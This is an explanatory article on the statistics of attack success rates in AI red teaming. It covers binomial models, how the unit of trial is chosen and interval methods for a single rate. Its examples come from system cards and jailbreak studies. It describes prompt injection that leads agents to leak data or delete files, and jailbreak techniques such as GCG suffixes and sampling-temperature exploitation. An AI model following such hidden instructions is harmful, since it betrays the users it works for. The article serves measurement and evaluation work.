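# Confidence intervals for attack success rates and the reporting of rare severe failures

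## What a success rate measures and what a confidence interval says

An attack success rate is the share of attacks on an AI system that succeed. Testers write prompts or build situations meant to draw out behaviour the developer has ruled out, such as giving instructions for a weapon or leaking a password, and count how often they get it. This is called red teaming. An attack that gets a system to comply with a request it should refuse is a jailbreak. Red teaming began mainly as a search for examples. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes how testers now routinely use success rates to argue that one system is safer than another, or that a fix has worked. These rates come from samples, often small ones, and a confidence interval is the usual way to express how far chance could have moved them.

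Suppose a tester makes 200 attempts, three succeed, and the published result is "1.5%". A test with 300 successes in 20,000 attempts would give the same percentage but a much more precise estimate. A standard 95% interval runs from about 0.3% to 4.3% for the small test and from about 1.3% to 1.7% for the large one. Readers can calculate the percentage from "3 of 200", but they can't recover the counts from "1.5%" alone. The percentage also leaves out what counted as an attempt (one message, or an afternoon of trying), how the tester picked the attacks, who decided that an attack had worked, and what the three successful attacks did.

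### Observed rate and true rate

A *trial* is one unit of testing that ends in success or failure; in this example it is one attempt. "Success" means success for the attacker, so it is bad for the developer. An attack success rate is an *observed rate*, the number of successes divided by the number of trials. It estimates the *true rate*, the long-run probability of success, which nobody can observe directly.

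Describing test results is easily confused with predicting future ones because the same figure is used for both. "Three of these 200 attempts succeeded" is a description, while "about 1.5% of attacks like these succeed" is an inference about attacks that nobody has tried yet. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this with a drug trial in which 65% of treated patients survive three years, against 40% of the others. Those figures are facts about the patients in the trial, and any claim about future patients needs further support. Calling the system safe also requires assuming that the rate measures what people mean by safety.

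What exactly is the true rate a rate of? Chouldechova and colleagues call it the attack success probability, and their definition needs three ingredients: a criterion for success, a distribution of harmful requests, and the conditions of the attack, including what the attacker knows and has to work with. For the simplest case, with one response to each request, it is

p = Pr[ s(L(P), P) = 1 ], with P drawn from D.

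Here P is a request, D is the distribution of requests, L(P) is the system's response under the stated conditions, and s equals 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The attack success rate p depends on all of these, so a system has a separate rate for each combination of requests, conditions and criterion. If a report gives a percentage without specifying them, readers can't tell which rate it estimates.

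### The binomial model

To get from an observed rate to a true rate one needs a model of how chance produces the count. The standard choice is the binomial model, which also describes the number of heads in a series of coin flips. If each of n trials succeeds with probability p, the probability of exactly k successes is

Pr(k successes) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!) counts the ways to place k successes among n trials. With n = 200 and a true rate of exactly 1.5%, the formula gives a 23% chance of three successes. It also gives a 5% chance of none at all and an 8% chance of six or more. So one and the same system could easily earn a published figure of 0% or of 3%, with nothing changed but luck.

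The formula rests on three assumptions, and attack tests can break each of them.

*The number of trials is fixed in advance.* If a tester instead keeps attacking until the third success, the number of attempts is left to chance, and the estimated success rate is too high on average. Stopping early because few attacks have succeeded makes the estimate too low.

The binomial model assumes that every trial has the same probability of success. Some prompts work better than others, but the assumption still holds if the tester draws each prompt at random from a large pool, because before the draw each trial's chance of success is the average over the pool. With a fixed list of prompts, the chances differ from trial to trial, and the count varies less than the model predicts. For example, a list of three prompts that always work and 197 that never do will give 3 successes in 200 every time, with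 no sampling error for that list. In general, if trial i has probability p_i and the average is m, the variance of the count over n trials is n × m × (1 − m) − Σ(p_i − m)², and the binomial model omits the second term.

The tester's question determines which of these situations applies. NIST's *New Report* (2026), a summary of the US standards agency's publication AI 800-3, distinguishes performance on the fixed set of items in a test from performance across the wider universe of similar items. The simple average gives much the same estimate for both, but the textbook interval around it is too wide for the fixed set and valid for the wider universe. Most people who quote an attack success rate mean the wider universe. But attack prompts are seldom drawn at random. People write them or programs search for them, so treating them as a sample of "attacks like these" is a judgement that testers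 can't check by calculation.

*The trials are independent.* Once p is known, the outcome of one trial should not help predict the next. Ten runs of the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so 200 related attempts can provide much less information than 200 independent ones.

### What "95%" refers to

Suppose the tester repeats the exercise many times, each time with 200 fresh prompts from the same pool, the same system and the same criterion for success. The number of successes and the interval computed from it will vary between repeats, but the true rate will not. A method produces 95% confidence intervals if, whatever the true rate is, 95% of the intervals in this long series contain it.

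The confidence interval from a single test contains the possible true rates that are reasonably consistent with the result. For example, a test might find 3 successes in 200 attempts. If the true rate were 4%, three or fewer successes would occur in about 4% of such tests, which is unusual but plausible. If it were 0.5%, three or more would occur in about 8% of tests. If it were 6%, three or fewer would occur in about 0.2% of tests, so a 95% interval excludes that rate.

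A method's *coverage* is the share of its intervals that contain the true rate, and it can differ from the stated confidence level. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, measured coverage by simulation, where the true rate is known because the experimenter chose it. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1, generated 200 artificial tests for each rate at each of four sample sizes, and checked how often the interval contained the true rate. With 100 trials per test, the textbook "95%" interval did so only 92.5% of the time because it was too narrow, which nobody could have told from a single interval. Good coverage isn't enough, because an interval from 0% to 100% always contains the true rate, so *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) scores methods on width as well.

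A two-sided interval guards against error in both directions: the true rate may lie below the lower end or above the upper one. Safety questions often concern only one direction. If a developer wants to know whether the true rate could be as high as 4%, the right tool is an *upper bound*, the highest true rate compatible with the data at a stated confidence. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, make the same point about drugs, where the practical question may be whether a new drug is at least as good as the old one. For 3 successes in 200, the exact binomial method gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 3.8%, while the upper end of the two-sided 95% interval is about 4.3%. Both figures are correct, but the one-sided bound puts the whole 5% allowance for error on one side, while the two-sided interval splits it between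 both. Readers need to know which one a report uses, because a switch from the two-sided interval to the one-sided bound can look like an improvement in the system.

### What it doesn't refer to

In "95% interval, 0.3% to 4.3%", the 95% is how often the procedure would produce an interval containing the true rate, a figure known before anyone collects data. It is not the probability that the true rate lies between 0.3% and 4.3%. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) attributes this misreading to confusing the procedure with the particular interval it produced. In the paper's simplest example, a procedure takes two independent measurements of some quantity. It reports an interval containing every number if the first measurement is larger than the second, and an empty interval otherwise. This captures the true value half the time,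 so it is a valid 50% confidence procedure. Yet each interval it reports either certainly contains the true value or certainly does not, so 50% is not the probability that a particular interval contains it.

People often misinterpret confidence intervals. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies of how people interpret statistical results. In the best known of the studies on intervals, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six statements about a 95% interval, all false under the strict theory. About 2% rejected all six, and experience made almost no difference. The test was harsh, because one of the "false" statements was that we can be 95% confident that the true mean lies in the interval, which is how some textbooks put it. But other studies in the review had similar results.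 A related error is to expect 95% of future results to fall inside the current interval. Greenland and colleagues calculate that even under ideal conditions, with two independent studies of equal precision, the second estimate falls inside the first study's 95% interval only about 83% of the time. A repeat test can therefore fall outside the old interval even if the system has not changed.

A Bayesian *credible interval* does support the statement people want to make: a 95% credible interval contains the true rate with 95% probability, given the prior and the model. The prior is a distribution that describes how plausible each true rate was before the test, and the data are used to update it. If every rate from 0% to 100% was equally plausible beforehand, 3 successes in 200 give a credible interval of about 0.5% to 4.3%, close to the confidence interval. A prior centred on 1%, with about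 the weight of 100 earlier trials, gives about 0.4% to 2.9%. The second interval is narrower because its prior adds more information, or more opinion, so a reader who distrusts the prior has reason to distrust the interval. In a problem this simple, reading a confidence interval as a credible interval causes little numerical error when the prior is vague. The error is larger when there is strong prior evidence, because the confidence interval is calculated without it.

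### Sampling error and bias

A confidence interval accounts only for *sampling error*, the difference between the observed rate and the true rate that arises from testing these 200 attempts and not another 200. More trials reduce sampling error, but slowly, because halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many. The interval does not account for *bias*, which is error that remains however many trials are run because something in the test pushes the results in one direction.

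A larger test narrows the confidence interval but does not correct errors made by the judge, the person, rule or model that decides whether each attack succeeded. Suppose the true rate is 0.5% and the judge recognises every real success but also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless responses. The observed rate will then average about 1.5%. At that observed rate, a test of 200 attempts gives an interval from 0.3% to 4.3%, which is wide enough to include the true rate. A test of 20,000 attempts gives an interval from 1.3% to 1.7%, which excludes it.

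The choice of prompts can do the same. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts, ten for each of 16 kinds of policy violation. In the political category, they judged that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one of the ten prompts; seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. The original study had reported success rates above 80% in that category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and had interpreted them as a failure to enforce the policy. A confidence interval around such a rate could be statistically sound even though many of the counted successes were answers the models were free to give.

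Selection after the fact is harder to spot, because every number in the report may be accurate. Suppose a developer runs five separate tests of 200 attempts each on a system with a true rate of 1.5% and publishes only the lowest result. The published rate has about a two in three chance of being 0.5% or less, compared with about one in five for a single test chosen beforehand. Greenland and colleagues say that every interval assumes no such selection took place, and that people state this assumption less often than any other.

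A single percentage describes rare and severe failures especially poorly. If 3 of 200 attempts succeed, the rate is 1.5%, but one more success would raise it to 2% and one fewer would lower it to 1%. If the true rate is one in 10,000, about 98% of 200-attempt tests will record no successes, yet a service that faces a million such attempts should expect around a hundred. The percentage also ignores severity, because a rude reply and a working exploit each count as one success.

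## Deciding what counts as one trial

Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 5 against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for somebody else. In the coding part of the test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that, when the model used extended thinking and had no added safeguards, 0.56% of the attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios (about 33%). Both percentages are attack success rates calculated from the same 8,000 attempts, but the second is almost 60 times the first because it counts each scenario, rather than each attempt, as one trial.

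Both figures are valid, but they estimate different true rates. A tester has to choose between them before computing an interval, since n is 8,000 for one and 40 for the other.

### The candidate units

Five units are in common use.

| Trial | It succeeds if | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| Response | this one output meets the criterion | chance that a single output is a failure |
| Attempt | one try, perhaps several messages long, gets the attacker what they wanted | chance that one try works |
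| Prompt | at least one of k tries at the same request works | share of requests that k tries can get answered |
| Scenario | at least one of k tries works against the same task, tools and data | share of situations that k tries can break |
| Campaign | an attacker who learns from each failure gets through within a stated budget | chance that such an attacker gets through |

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that most published attack success rates, despite the name, are shares of attack *goals* achieved, not shares of attacks that work. A goal is usually one harmful request, such as a request for help with a phishing site. Studies differ in how many tries they allow at each goal, so a tester can raise the rate by allowing more tries, without improving the attack or changing the system.

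The earlier definition of the true rate covered one response per request. With several responses it also needs a rule for combining them. If one success is enough, the true rate is

p_k = Pr[ s(L(P)_j, P) = 1 for at least one j from 1 to k ], with P drawn from D,

where L(P)_j is the j-th response to request P. This is the *within-k* rate, and with k = 1 it is the *one-shot* rate.

The right unit depends on what the attacker can do. A criminal who emails a hidden instruction to thousands of strangers' AI assistants may get one try at each, so it makes sense to count each attempt as a trial. Someone at home who wants instructions for a weapon can ask again and again with little effort, so the chance that a single response complies is a poor guide to whether that person will succeed. If the provider closes accounts after a few suspicious requests, k, the number of attempts per trial, should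 be small. In discussing its own test, Anthropic notes that real attackers seldom get to practise on the exact target and that repeated attempts make detection more likely.

When an attack uses several templates, its success rate can also mean either the rate for the best single template or the share of requests on which at least one template works. Suppose a tester tries two templates on 100 requests, and each works on 30, with no overlap. The first rate is 30%, and the second, which assumes an attacker can try both templates on every request, is 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues found both kinds of rate labeled "Top-1" in well-known jailbreak papers.

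Reporting the best template's success rate also overstates it if the tester picks and scores the template on the same requests. If 20 templates each have a true rate of 10% and are tested on 50 requests, the best observed rate will average about 18.5%, assuming the templates' results are independent. On a fresh set of requests, the chosen template would average 10%.

### The chance of at least one success in k attempts

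Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 1%, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% in 10 attempts, 50% in 69, and 63% in 100. When k × p is well below 1, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is close to k × p, so ten attempts are about ten times as likely to produce a success as one.

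Putting a published average rate into this formula works only if every prompt has the same chance of success. Suppose two sets of 100 prompts both have an average one-shot success rate of 2%. In the even set, each prompt works 2% of the time. In the uneven set, four prompts work half the time and the other 96 never work.

| Attempts per prompt | Even set: prompts answered | Uneven set: prompts answered |
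|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 3.9% |
| 15 | 26.1% | 4.0% |
| 50 | 63.6% | 4.0% |

In the uneven set, more attempts soon stop helping, because the attack has already succeeded on the four weak prompts and will never succeed on the rest. A test with one attempt per prompt can't distinguish the two sets, however many prompts it includes, so the tester has to try the same prompts repeatedly.

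The average does put limits on the within-k rate. For a set of prompts with different values of p, the true within-k rate is 1 minus the average of (1 − p)^k. That function is convex in p, so by Jensen's inequality its average is at least as large as its value at the average p. If m is the average one-shot rate, then

m ≤ within-k rate ≤ 1 − (1 − m)^k.

The upper limit applies when all prompts are equally likely to succeed, and the lower one when each prompt either always works or never does. A system that gives the same answer every time is at the lower limit, since asking again changes nothing. For m = 2% and k = 50, the limits are 2% and 64%, a range too wide to be very useful. Both limits assume that repeated attempts with the same prompt are independent and that the attacker doesn't learn from earlier attempts.

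With several attempts on each prompt, a tester can estimate the within-k rate directly. If c of n attempts on a prompt succeeded, the chance that k of them picked at random include a success is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), and the estimate is the average of this over prompts. (Going beyond k = n takes further assumptions, which belong with the methods for estimating very low rates.)

The computer-use part of the Opus 5 test shows how much the direct estimate can matter. The attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. Anthropic reports that 0.54% of attempts succeeded, which is 15 out of 2,800, and that attacks succeeded in only one scenario, so all 15 successes came from it. If the order of the attempts doesn't matter, 15 attempts picked at random from that scenario's 200 would include a success about 70% of the time, which makes the within-15 rate over all 14 scenarios about 5%. The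 shortcut from the average gives nearly 8%. The error is much larger at 200 attempts, where the shortcut predicts that 66% of scenarios, or about nine, would be breached, but only one was.

### Best of 392 against one shot

Yangsibo Huang and colleagues compared two attacks on Meta's chat model Llama 2 13B. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) searches for a string of odd-looking text that makes the model comply when added to a request. Generation Exploitation, their own method, leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. Huang's team reported success rates of 0.31 for GCG and 0.89 for Generation Exploitation, and concluded that their method was more effective.

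Chouldechova and colleagues worked out what each number estimates. For GCG, the search ran for 500 steps, and the model then gave one response to each request with the final string attached. For Generation Exploitation, the model gave eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. So GCG's 0.31 is the success rate for a single response, while Generation Exploitation's 0.89 is close to the rate of at least one success in 392 responses. A request with only a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392, so the comparison isn't like for like. A fairer test would have let GCG use 392 of the 500 strings it produced. Generation Exploitation might still have had the higher rate, but we can't tell from the published figures.

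Chouldechova's team reran the experiment on two sizes of Llama 2, with 100 harmful requests and 49 responses to each request under each of 49 settings. The one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is), while the within-49 rate rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on a given try, but more of them moved from almost no chance to a small one, and 49 tries can turn a small chance into a large one. As with the even and uneven sets, similar averages led to very different results for a persistent attacker, this time in a real model.

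Another rerun tested the baseline in a large comparison by Junjie Chu and colleagues, which covered 17 jailbreak methods and eight models. Each method had about 50 tries at a request, while the baseline, a plain request with no jailbreak, had one. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of the study's 160 published requests 50 times, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B at a temperature of 2.0, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. Chu's team had reported success rates on that model of 31% for the plain requests with one try, 88% for the best jailbreak, and less than 60% for most of the others.

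The two teams used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% may mean little. To reach 83%, the attacker has to control the temperature, which ordinary users of a chatbot usually can't do. Many of the 160 requests are also ones a model may properly answer, so the 83% is poor evidence that Llama 2 7B is dangerous. It is much better evidence about the jailbreaks, because it suggests that much of their apparent advantage came from the extra 49 tries. Chouldechova's team recommend that anyone who proposes a new jailbreak with k tries show that it beats k plain repetitions.

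They propose two conditions that together make a comparison of success rates meaningful. *Conceptual coherence* requires that a difference between the true rates behind the two figures would bear on the claim that one system is safer or one attack stronger. Comparing a one-shot rate with a within-392 rate fails this condition, and would fail it even with a million requests and a perfect judge. *Measurement validity* requires that each observed rate soundly measures its true rate. Harmless requests in a "harmful" set break this condition, as does a judge that makes more mistakes on one system than on another.

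Chouldechova's team found that papers frequently define their rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the published code, so readers often can't check for coherence. Fixing a mismatch afterwards is usually impossible unless the tester logged every attempt separately.

### A hundred probes by one attacker

Skilled attackers read each refusal and change their approach, so their attempts aren't draws from a fixed pool. Suppose a tester makes 100 probes against one system. The first 60 fail. The 61st, a request disguised as an error message, works, and the tester reuses the trick for the remaining 39 probes, of which 35 work. That is 36 successes in 100, but 36% isn't an estimate of anything stable, because it depends on when the tester found the trick and how long they carried on afterwards. If the tester had stopped at the first success, the figure would have been 1 in 61, or 1.6%.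 With another 900 probes using the same trick at the same success rate, it would have been over 80%.

All three assumptions of the binomial model fail in this example. The probability of success jumps at probe 61, each outcome affects the next probe, and the number of probes may depend on the results. Whether the attacker got through within 100 probes is still well defined. They did, so the afternoon counts as one trial with one success. To estimate a rate, the tester needs more afternoons, preferably with different people who haven't shared notes. If seven of 20 such campaigns get through, the data are seven successes in 20 trials.

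The formula for k attempts has a version that allows for learning. Let h_j be the chance that attempt j succeeds, given that all the earlier ones failed. The chance of success within k attempts is then

1 − (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2) … (1 − h_k).

This holds for any attacker and reduces to 1 − (1 − p)^k if every h_j equals p. With uneven prompts and no learning, h_j falls, because a prompt on which several attempts have failed is probably a hard one. In the uneven set above, h_j starts at 2% and is below 0.1% by the sixth attempt. A good attacker can make h_j rise, and can then succeed more often than the upper limit suggested by the average one-shot rate.

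Twenty adaptive campaigns of 100 probes each count as 20 trials, not 2,000 independent ones. Recording when each campaign first succeeded still shows how many succeeded within 10, 50 and 100 probes. If 100 different prompts are written in advance and sent without regard to the replies, each attempt can count as a trial, although prompts that share a scenario or a trick still require a wider interval.

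Even whole campaigns can be linked, because an attacker who finds a trick in one scenario will try it in the next. In the Opus 5 coding test, the attacker was Shade, a tool supplied by the company Gray Swan that had trained on the same 40 scenarios against earlier models. Anthropic describes this as a deliberately permissive threat model. The result of 13 out of 40 is therefore the success rate of an attacker that had practiced on these scenarios, and it doesn't measure how well the attacker would do on 40 new ones.

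### The unit in current system cards

Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, the document it published about the model's tests and risks, also reports a benchmark built with Gray Swan, government institutes and other developers. The benchmark has 28 scenarios in which a hidden instruction is meant to make an agent do something irreversible, such as sending out private data or deleting files. The attacks came from a red-teaming competition, and Anthropic kept 1,130 that transferred well between models. An attacker succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts.

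The 2.0% is the estimated probability that an attacker with 15 tries succeeds. It can't be the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded, because one scenario in 28 would be 3.6%. Since the number of tries is reported beside the estimate, readers can at least tell what kind of attacker it describes.

The same benchmark shows why one-attempt and 15-attempt rates should not be converted into each other. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed 3.1% of the time on one attempt and 20.0% within 15. If every scenario and attack were equally effective, 3.1% would imply about 38% within 15, which is an upper limit. Opus 5 also falls below its upper limit of about 3%. The ratio between the two models also depends on the number of attempts. Sol failed roughly 15 times as often as Opus 5 on one attempt and 10 times as often within 15. The comparison is also weaker because Anthropic ran its own models without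 added safeguards but tested its competitors' models through their public services, which may include such safeguards.

Anthropic reports both the success rate per attempt and the scenario count for its tests with adaptive attackers. The last column here shows the number of scenarios in which an attack would be expected to succeed if all scenarios were equally vulnerable.

| Opus 5 test (with thinking, no added safeguards) | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios that gave way | Expected if equally weak |
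|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 9 |
| Browser use | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 41 |

Opus 5 looks more than six times as vulnerable in a browser as in coding if each attempt counts as a trial. If each scenario counts as a trial, coding looks almost four times as vulnerable as the browser, at 33% against 9%. This is partly because the coding attacker had 20 times as many tries, so the two scenario rates aren't comparable. Coding and computer use had the same number of tries and nearly the same success rate per attempt, yet attacks succeeded in 33% of coding scenarios and 7% of computer-use scenarios. That difference comes from how the successes were spread across scenarios, though it is uncertain because there were only 14 computer-use scenarios.

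The choice of unit can affect whether a safeguard seems to help. When Anthropic gave another model, Claude Mythos 5, a filter that inspects incoming material, the success rate per attempt in coding fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded rose from 8 to 11. Both changes are small enough to be chance, but a developer could have made the filter look helpful or harmful by publishing only one of them.

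Other tests in the same card use other units. For malicious coding requests, Anthropic ran 61 prompts ten times each, and Opus 5 refused in 89% of the runs. The remaining 11% might come from about seven prompts that the model always obeys, or from all 61 prompts if it obeys each about one time in nine. An attacker with ten tries per request would get about 11% of the requests answered in the first case and about 69% in the second. For election misuse, the trial is a conversation, and Anthropic ran ten conversations for each of 12 scenarios. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also separates its results, into static jailbreaks, multi-turn jailbreaks and prompt injection. This is sensible because an attacker can adjust to the model's replies in a conversation but not with a fixed prompt.

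The definition of a trial must also specify which system is under attack. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, its prompt injection tests include the fallback that users would encounter, in which a classifier can hand a request to the older Opus 4.8, so each attempt is against a system of two models and a classifier. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), these newer releases likewise share one underlying model but have different safeguards, so an attack success rate measured on one may not hold for the other.

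People who quote a percentage from a system card can easily leave out what counted as one trial. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, relays OpenAI's figure for how often that model withstood instructions hidden in outside content. The remaining 2.87% could describe very different risks. If a trial is one attempt, an attacker with 15 independent tries could succeed anywhere from 2.87% to about 35% of the time, depending on how evenly the weakness is spread across test cases. If a trial is a campaign of 15 tries, that attacker's chance of success is 2.87%.

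## Computing an interval for a single rate

Once a tester has decided what counts as a trial, they can compute an interval for the true rate from just the number of successes, k, and the number of trials, n. Several methods do this, and they disagree most when the rate is low. For 3 successes in 200 trials, the common 95% methods give upper limits between 3.2% and 4.5%, and one gives a lower limit below zero. All of them assume the binomial model, including independent trials.

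In the formulas below, p̂ = k/n is the observed rate, and z is 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval or 1.645 for a one-sided 95% bound.

### Wald

Under the binomial model, the observed rate varies from test to test with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate. For large n, the variation roughly follows a normal curve, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre. The tester doesn't know p, so the Wald interval uses the observed rate in its place:

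p̂ ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

For 3 successes in 200, the estimated standard deviation (the standard error) is √(0.015 × 0.985 / 200) = 0.0086, and the interval runs from −0.18% to 3.18%. The lower limit is impossible because a rate can't be negative, and this rate can't be zero either, since three attacks worked. The *proportion_confint* function in statsmodels, a Python statistics library, can hide the problem because it cuts Wald limits off at 0 and 1, which turns this result into "0% to 3.2%".

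The formula is in most introductory textbooks. Bowyer and colleagues also found it in several recent works on evaluating language models, including Meta's report on Llama 3.

### Wilson

In 1927 Edwin Wilson published an interval that uses the same normal approximation but doesn't substitute p̂ for p. The tester considers every possible true rate and keeps those that the observed rate doesn't contradict, each time using the standard deviation that the candidate rate implies. This check is called a score test. A candidate p stays in the interval if

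|p̂ − p| ≤ z × √(p(1 − p)/n).

If the true rate were 4%, the observed rate would have a standard deviation of 1.39 percentage points, so an observed 1.5% would be 1.8 standard deviations below 4%. That is within 1.96, so the interval includes 4%. The Wald method excludes 4% because it uses the smaller standard error calculated at 1.5%, which puts 4% about 2.9 standard errors away.

To find all the surviving candidates at once, square both sides and collect terms:

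(n + z²)p² − (2k + z²)p + k²/n ≤ 0.

The interval lies between the two roots of this quadratic:

(k + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z/(n + z²) × √(n p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4).

For 3 in 200, the quadratic is 203.84p² − 9.84p + 0.045, and its roots are 0.51% and 4.32%. The interval reaches 2.8 percentage points above the observed rate of 1.5% but only 1.0 point below it.

### Clopper–Pearson

The Clopper–Pearson interval, from 1934, uses binomial probabilities directly, with no normal curve. Its lower limit L is the true rate at which k or more successes would have a probability of exactly 2.5%. Its upper limit U is the rate at which k or fewer would have that probability:

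Σ (j = k to n) C(n, j) L^j (1 − L)^(n − j) = 0.025

Σ (j = 0 to k) C(n, j) U^j (1 − U)^(n − j) = 0.025.

For 3 in 200, the limits are 0.31% and 4.32%.

There is a shortcut that avoids solving these sums by trial and error. Imagine drawing n random numbers between 0 and 1. The number of them that fall below p has a binomial distribution, and at least k fall below p exactly when the k-th smallest does. The k-th smallest number follows a Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution, one of a family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two parameters. If B(q; a, b) is the value below which a share q of the Beta(a, b) distribution lies, then

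L = B(0.025; k, n − k + 1) and U = B(0.975; k + 1, n − k).

The one-sided 95% upper bound is B(0.95; k + 1, n − k), which for 3 in 200 is B(0.95; 4, 197) = 3.83%. (With no successes the lower limit is zero and the upper limit has a simple formula, which belongs with tests that find no failures.)

The *mid-P* variant counts only half the probability of the observed result in each tail, which shortens the interval to 0.38% to 4.03%.

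### Agresti–Coull

Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, wanted something almost as simple as Wald for teaching. They noticed that the centre of Wilson's interval is what the observed rate would be after adding z²/2 successes and z²/2 failures, or about two of each at 95% confidence. Their method applies the Wald formula to these adjusted counts. With ñ = n + z² and p̃ = (k + z²/2)/ñ, the interval is

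p̃ ± z × √(p̃(1 − p̃)/ñ).

For 3 in 200, p̃ is 2.41% and the interval runs from 0.31% to 4.52%. Adding exactly two successes and two failures, which is easier by hand, gives 0.33% to 4.57%. The Agresti–Coull interval has the same centre as Wilson's and is never shorter.

### Bayesian intervals

For a credible interval, Beta distributions are convenient priors because updating them is simple addition. If the prior is Beta(a, b), the distribution after k successes in n trials is Beta(k + a, n − k + b), and the 95% credible interval is

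B(0.025; k + a, n − k + b) to B(0.975; k + a, n − k + b).

The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), makes every rate equally plausible. For 3 successes in 200 attempts, it gives an interval of 0.54% to 4.30%. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), is a standard choice for a tester who doesn't want to favour any particular rate. It puts more weight near 0% and 100% than the uniform prior does, and gives an interval of 0.42% to 3.95%.

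In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) point out that the Jeffreys interval always lies inside the Clopper–Pearson interval and nearly matches the mid-P interval. Someone who distrusts priors can therefore use the Jeffreys interval as an approximation to the mid-P interval.

### The results side by side

| Method | 3 in 200, lower limit | 3 in 200, upper limit |
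|---|---|---|
| Wald | −0.18% | 3.18% |
| Wilson | 0.51% | 4.32% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.31% | 4.32% |
| Mid-P | 0.38% | 4.03% |
| Agresti–Coull | 0.31% | 4.52% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.54% | 4.30% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 0.42% | 3.95% |

The methods other than Wald agree fairly well. Testers could get the lowest upper limit by choosing Wald, so they should settle on a method before they see the count.

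The formulas work the same way near 100%. A developer might report that a system resisted 197 of 200 attacks, or 98.5%. The Wilson interval is 95.7% to 99.5%, the mirror image of the interval for 3 successes in 200. In a comment printed with the article by Brown and colleagues, Thomas Santner calls this symmetry the minimum requirement for any interval for a proportion, because two people who define "success" and "failure" in opposite ways should reach the same conclusion.

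The problems near 0% and 100% get worse with fewer trials. Suppose 49 of 50 attacks on a weak system succeed. Wald gives 94.1% to 101.9%, and even Agresti–Coull exceeds 100%, with an interval of 88.5% to 100.6%. Wilson gives 89.5% to 99.6%, and Clopper–Pearson gives 89.4% to 99.9%.

### How often the intervals contain the true rate

Unlike an impossible limit, poor coverage is hard to spot in a single result. But coverage is easy to calculate for any assumed true rate by computing the interval for every possible count, then adding up the probabilities of the counts whose intervals contain that rate.

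Suppose the true rate is 1% and the tester runs 100 trials.

| Successes | Probability | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.6% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 3.6% |
| 1 | 37.0% | −0.95% to 2.95% | 0.18% to 5.4% | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| 2 | 18.5% | −0.74% to 4.74% | 0.55% to 7.0% | 0.24% to 7.0% |
| 3 | 6.1% | −0.34% to 6.34% | 1.03% to 8.5% | 0.62% to 8.5% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 0.16% to 7.84% | 1.57% to 9.8% | 1.10% to 9.9% |
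| 5 | 0.3% | 0.73% to 9.27% | 2.15% to 11.2% | 1.64% to 11.3% |

The Wald interval contains the true rate of 1% when there are between one and five successes, which happens 63% of the time. So a "95%" interval misses the true rate in more than a third of tests. Nearly all the misses come from tests with no successes, where the estimated standard error is zero and the interval has no width.

Wilson's interval contains 1% for up to two successes and Clopper–Pearson's for up to three, so their coverage is 92.1% and 98.2% respectively. No adjustment would make either exactly 95%, because the interval for three successes either contains 1% or doesn't, and that choice changes the coverage by six points. This is why *Two-sided confidence interval of a binomial proportion* (2021) objects to the common name "exact" for Clopper–Pearson, since the interval's coverage isn't exact even though the probabilities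 used to compute it are.

The Wald interval's coverage does not improve steadily as trials are added. Brown and colleagues calculated that with a true rate of 0.5%, coverage climbs to 94.5% at 591 trials and then drops to 79.2% at 592. With one success in n trials, the upper Wald limit is about 2.96/n. This limit is just above 0.5% at 591 trials and just below it at 592, so the interval from a test with exactly one success no longer contains the true rate. Coverage then recovers to 94.8% at 953 trials but falls to 85.2% at 954, where the interval from a test with two successes also excludes the true rate.

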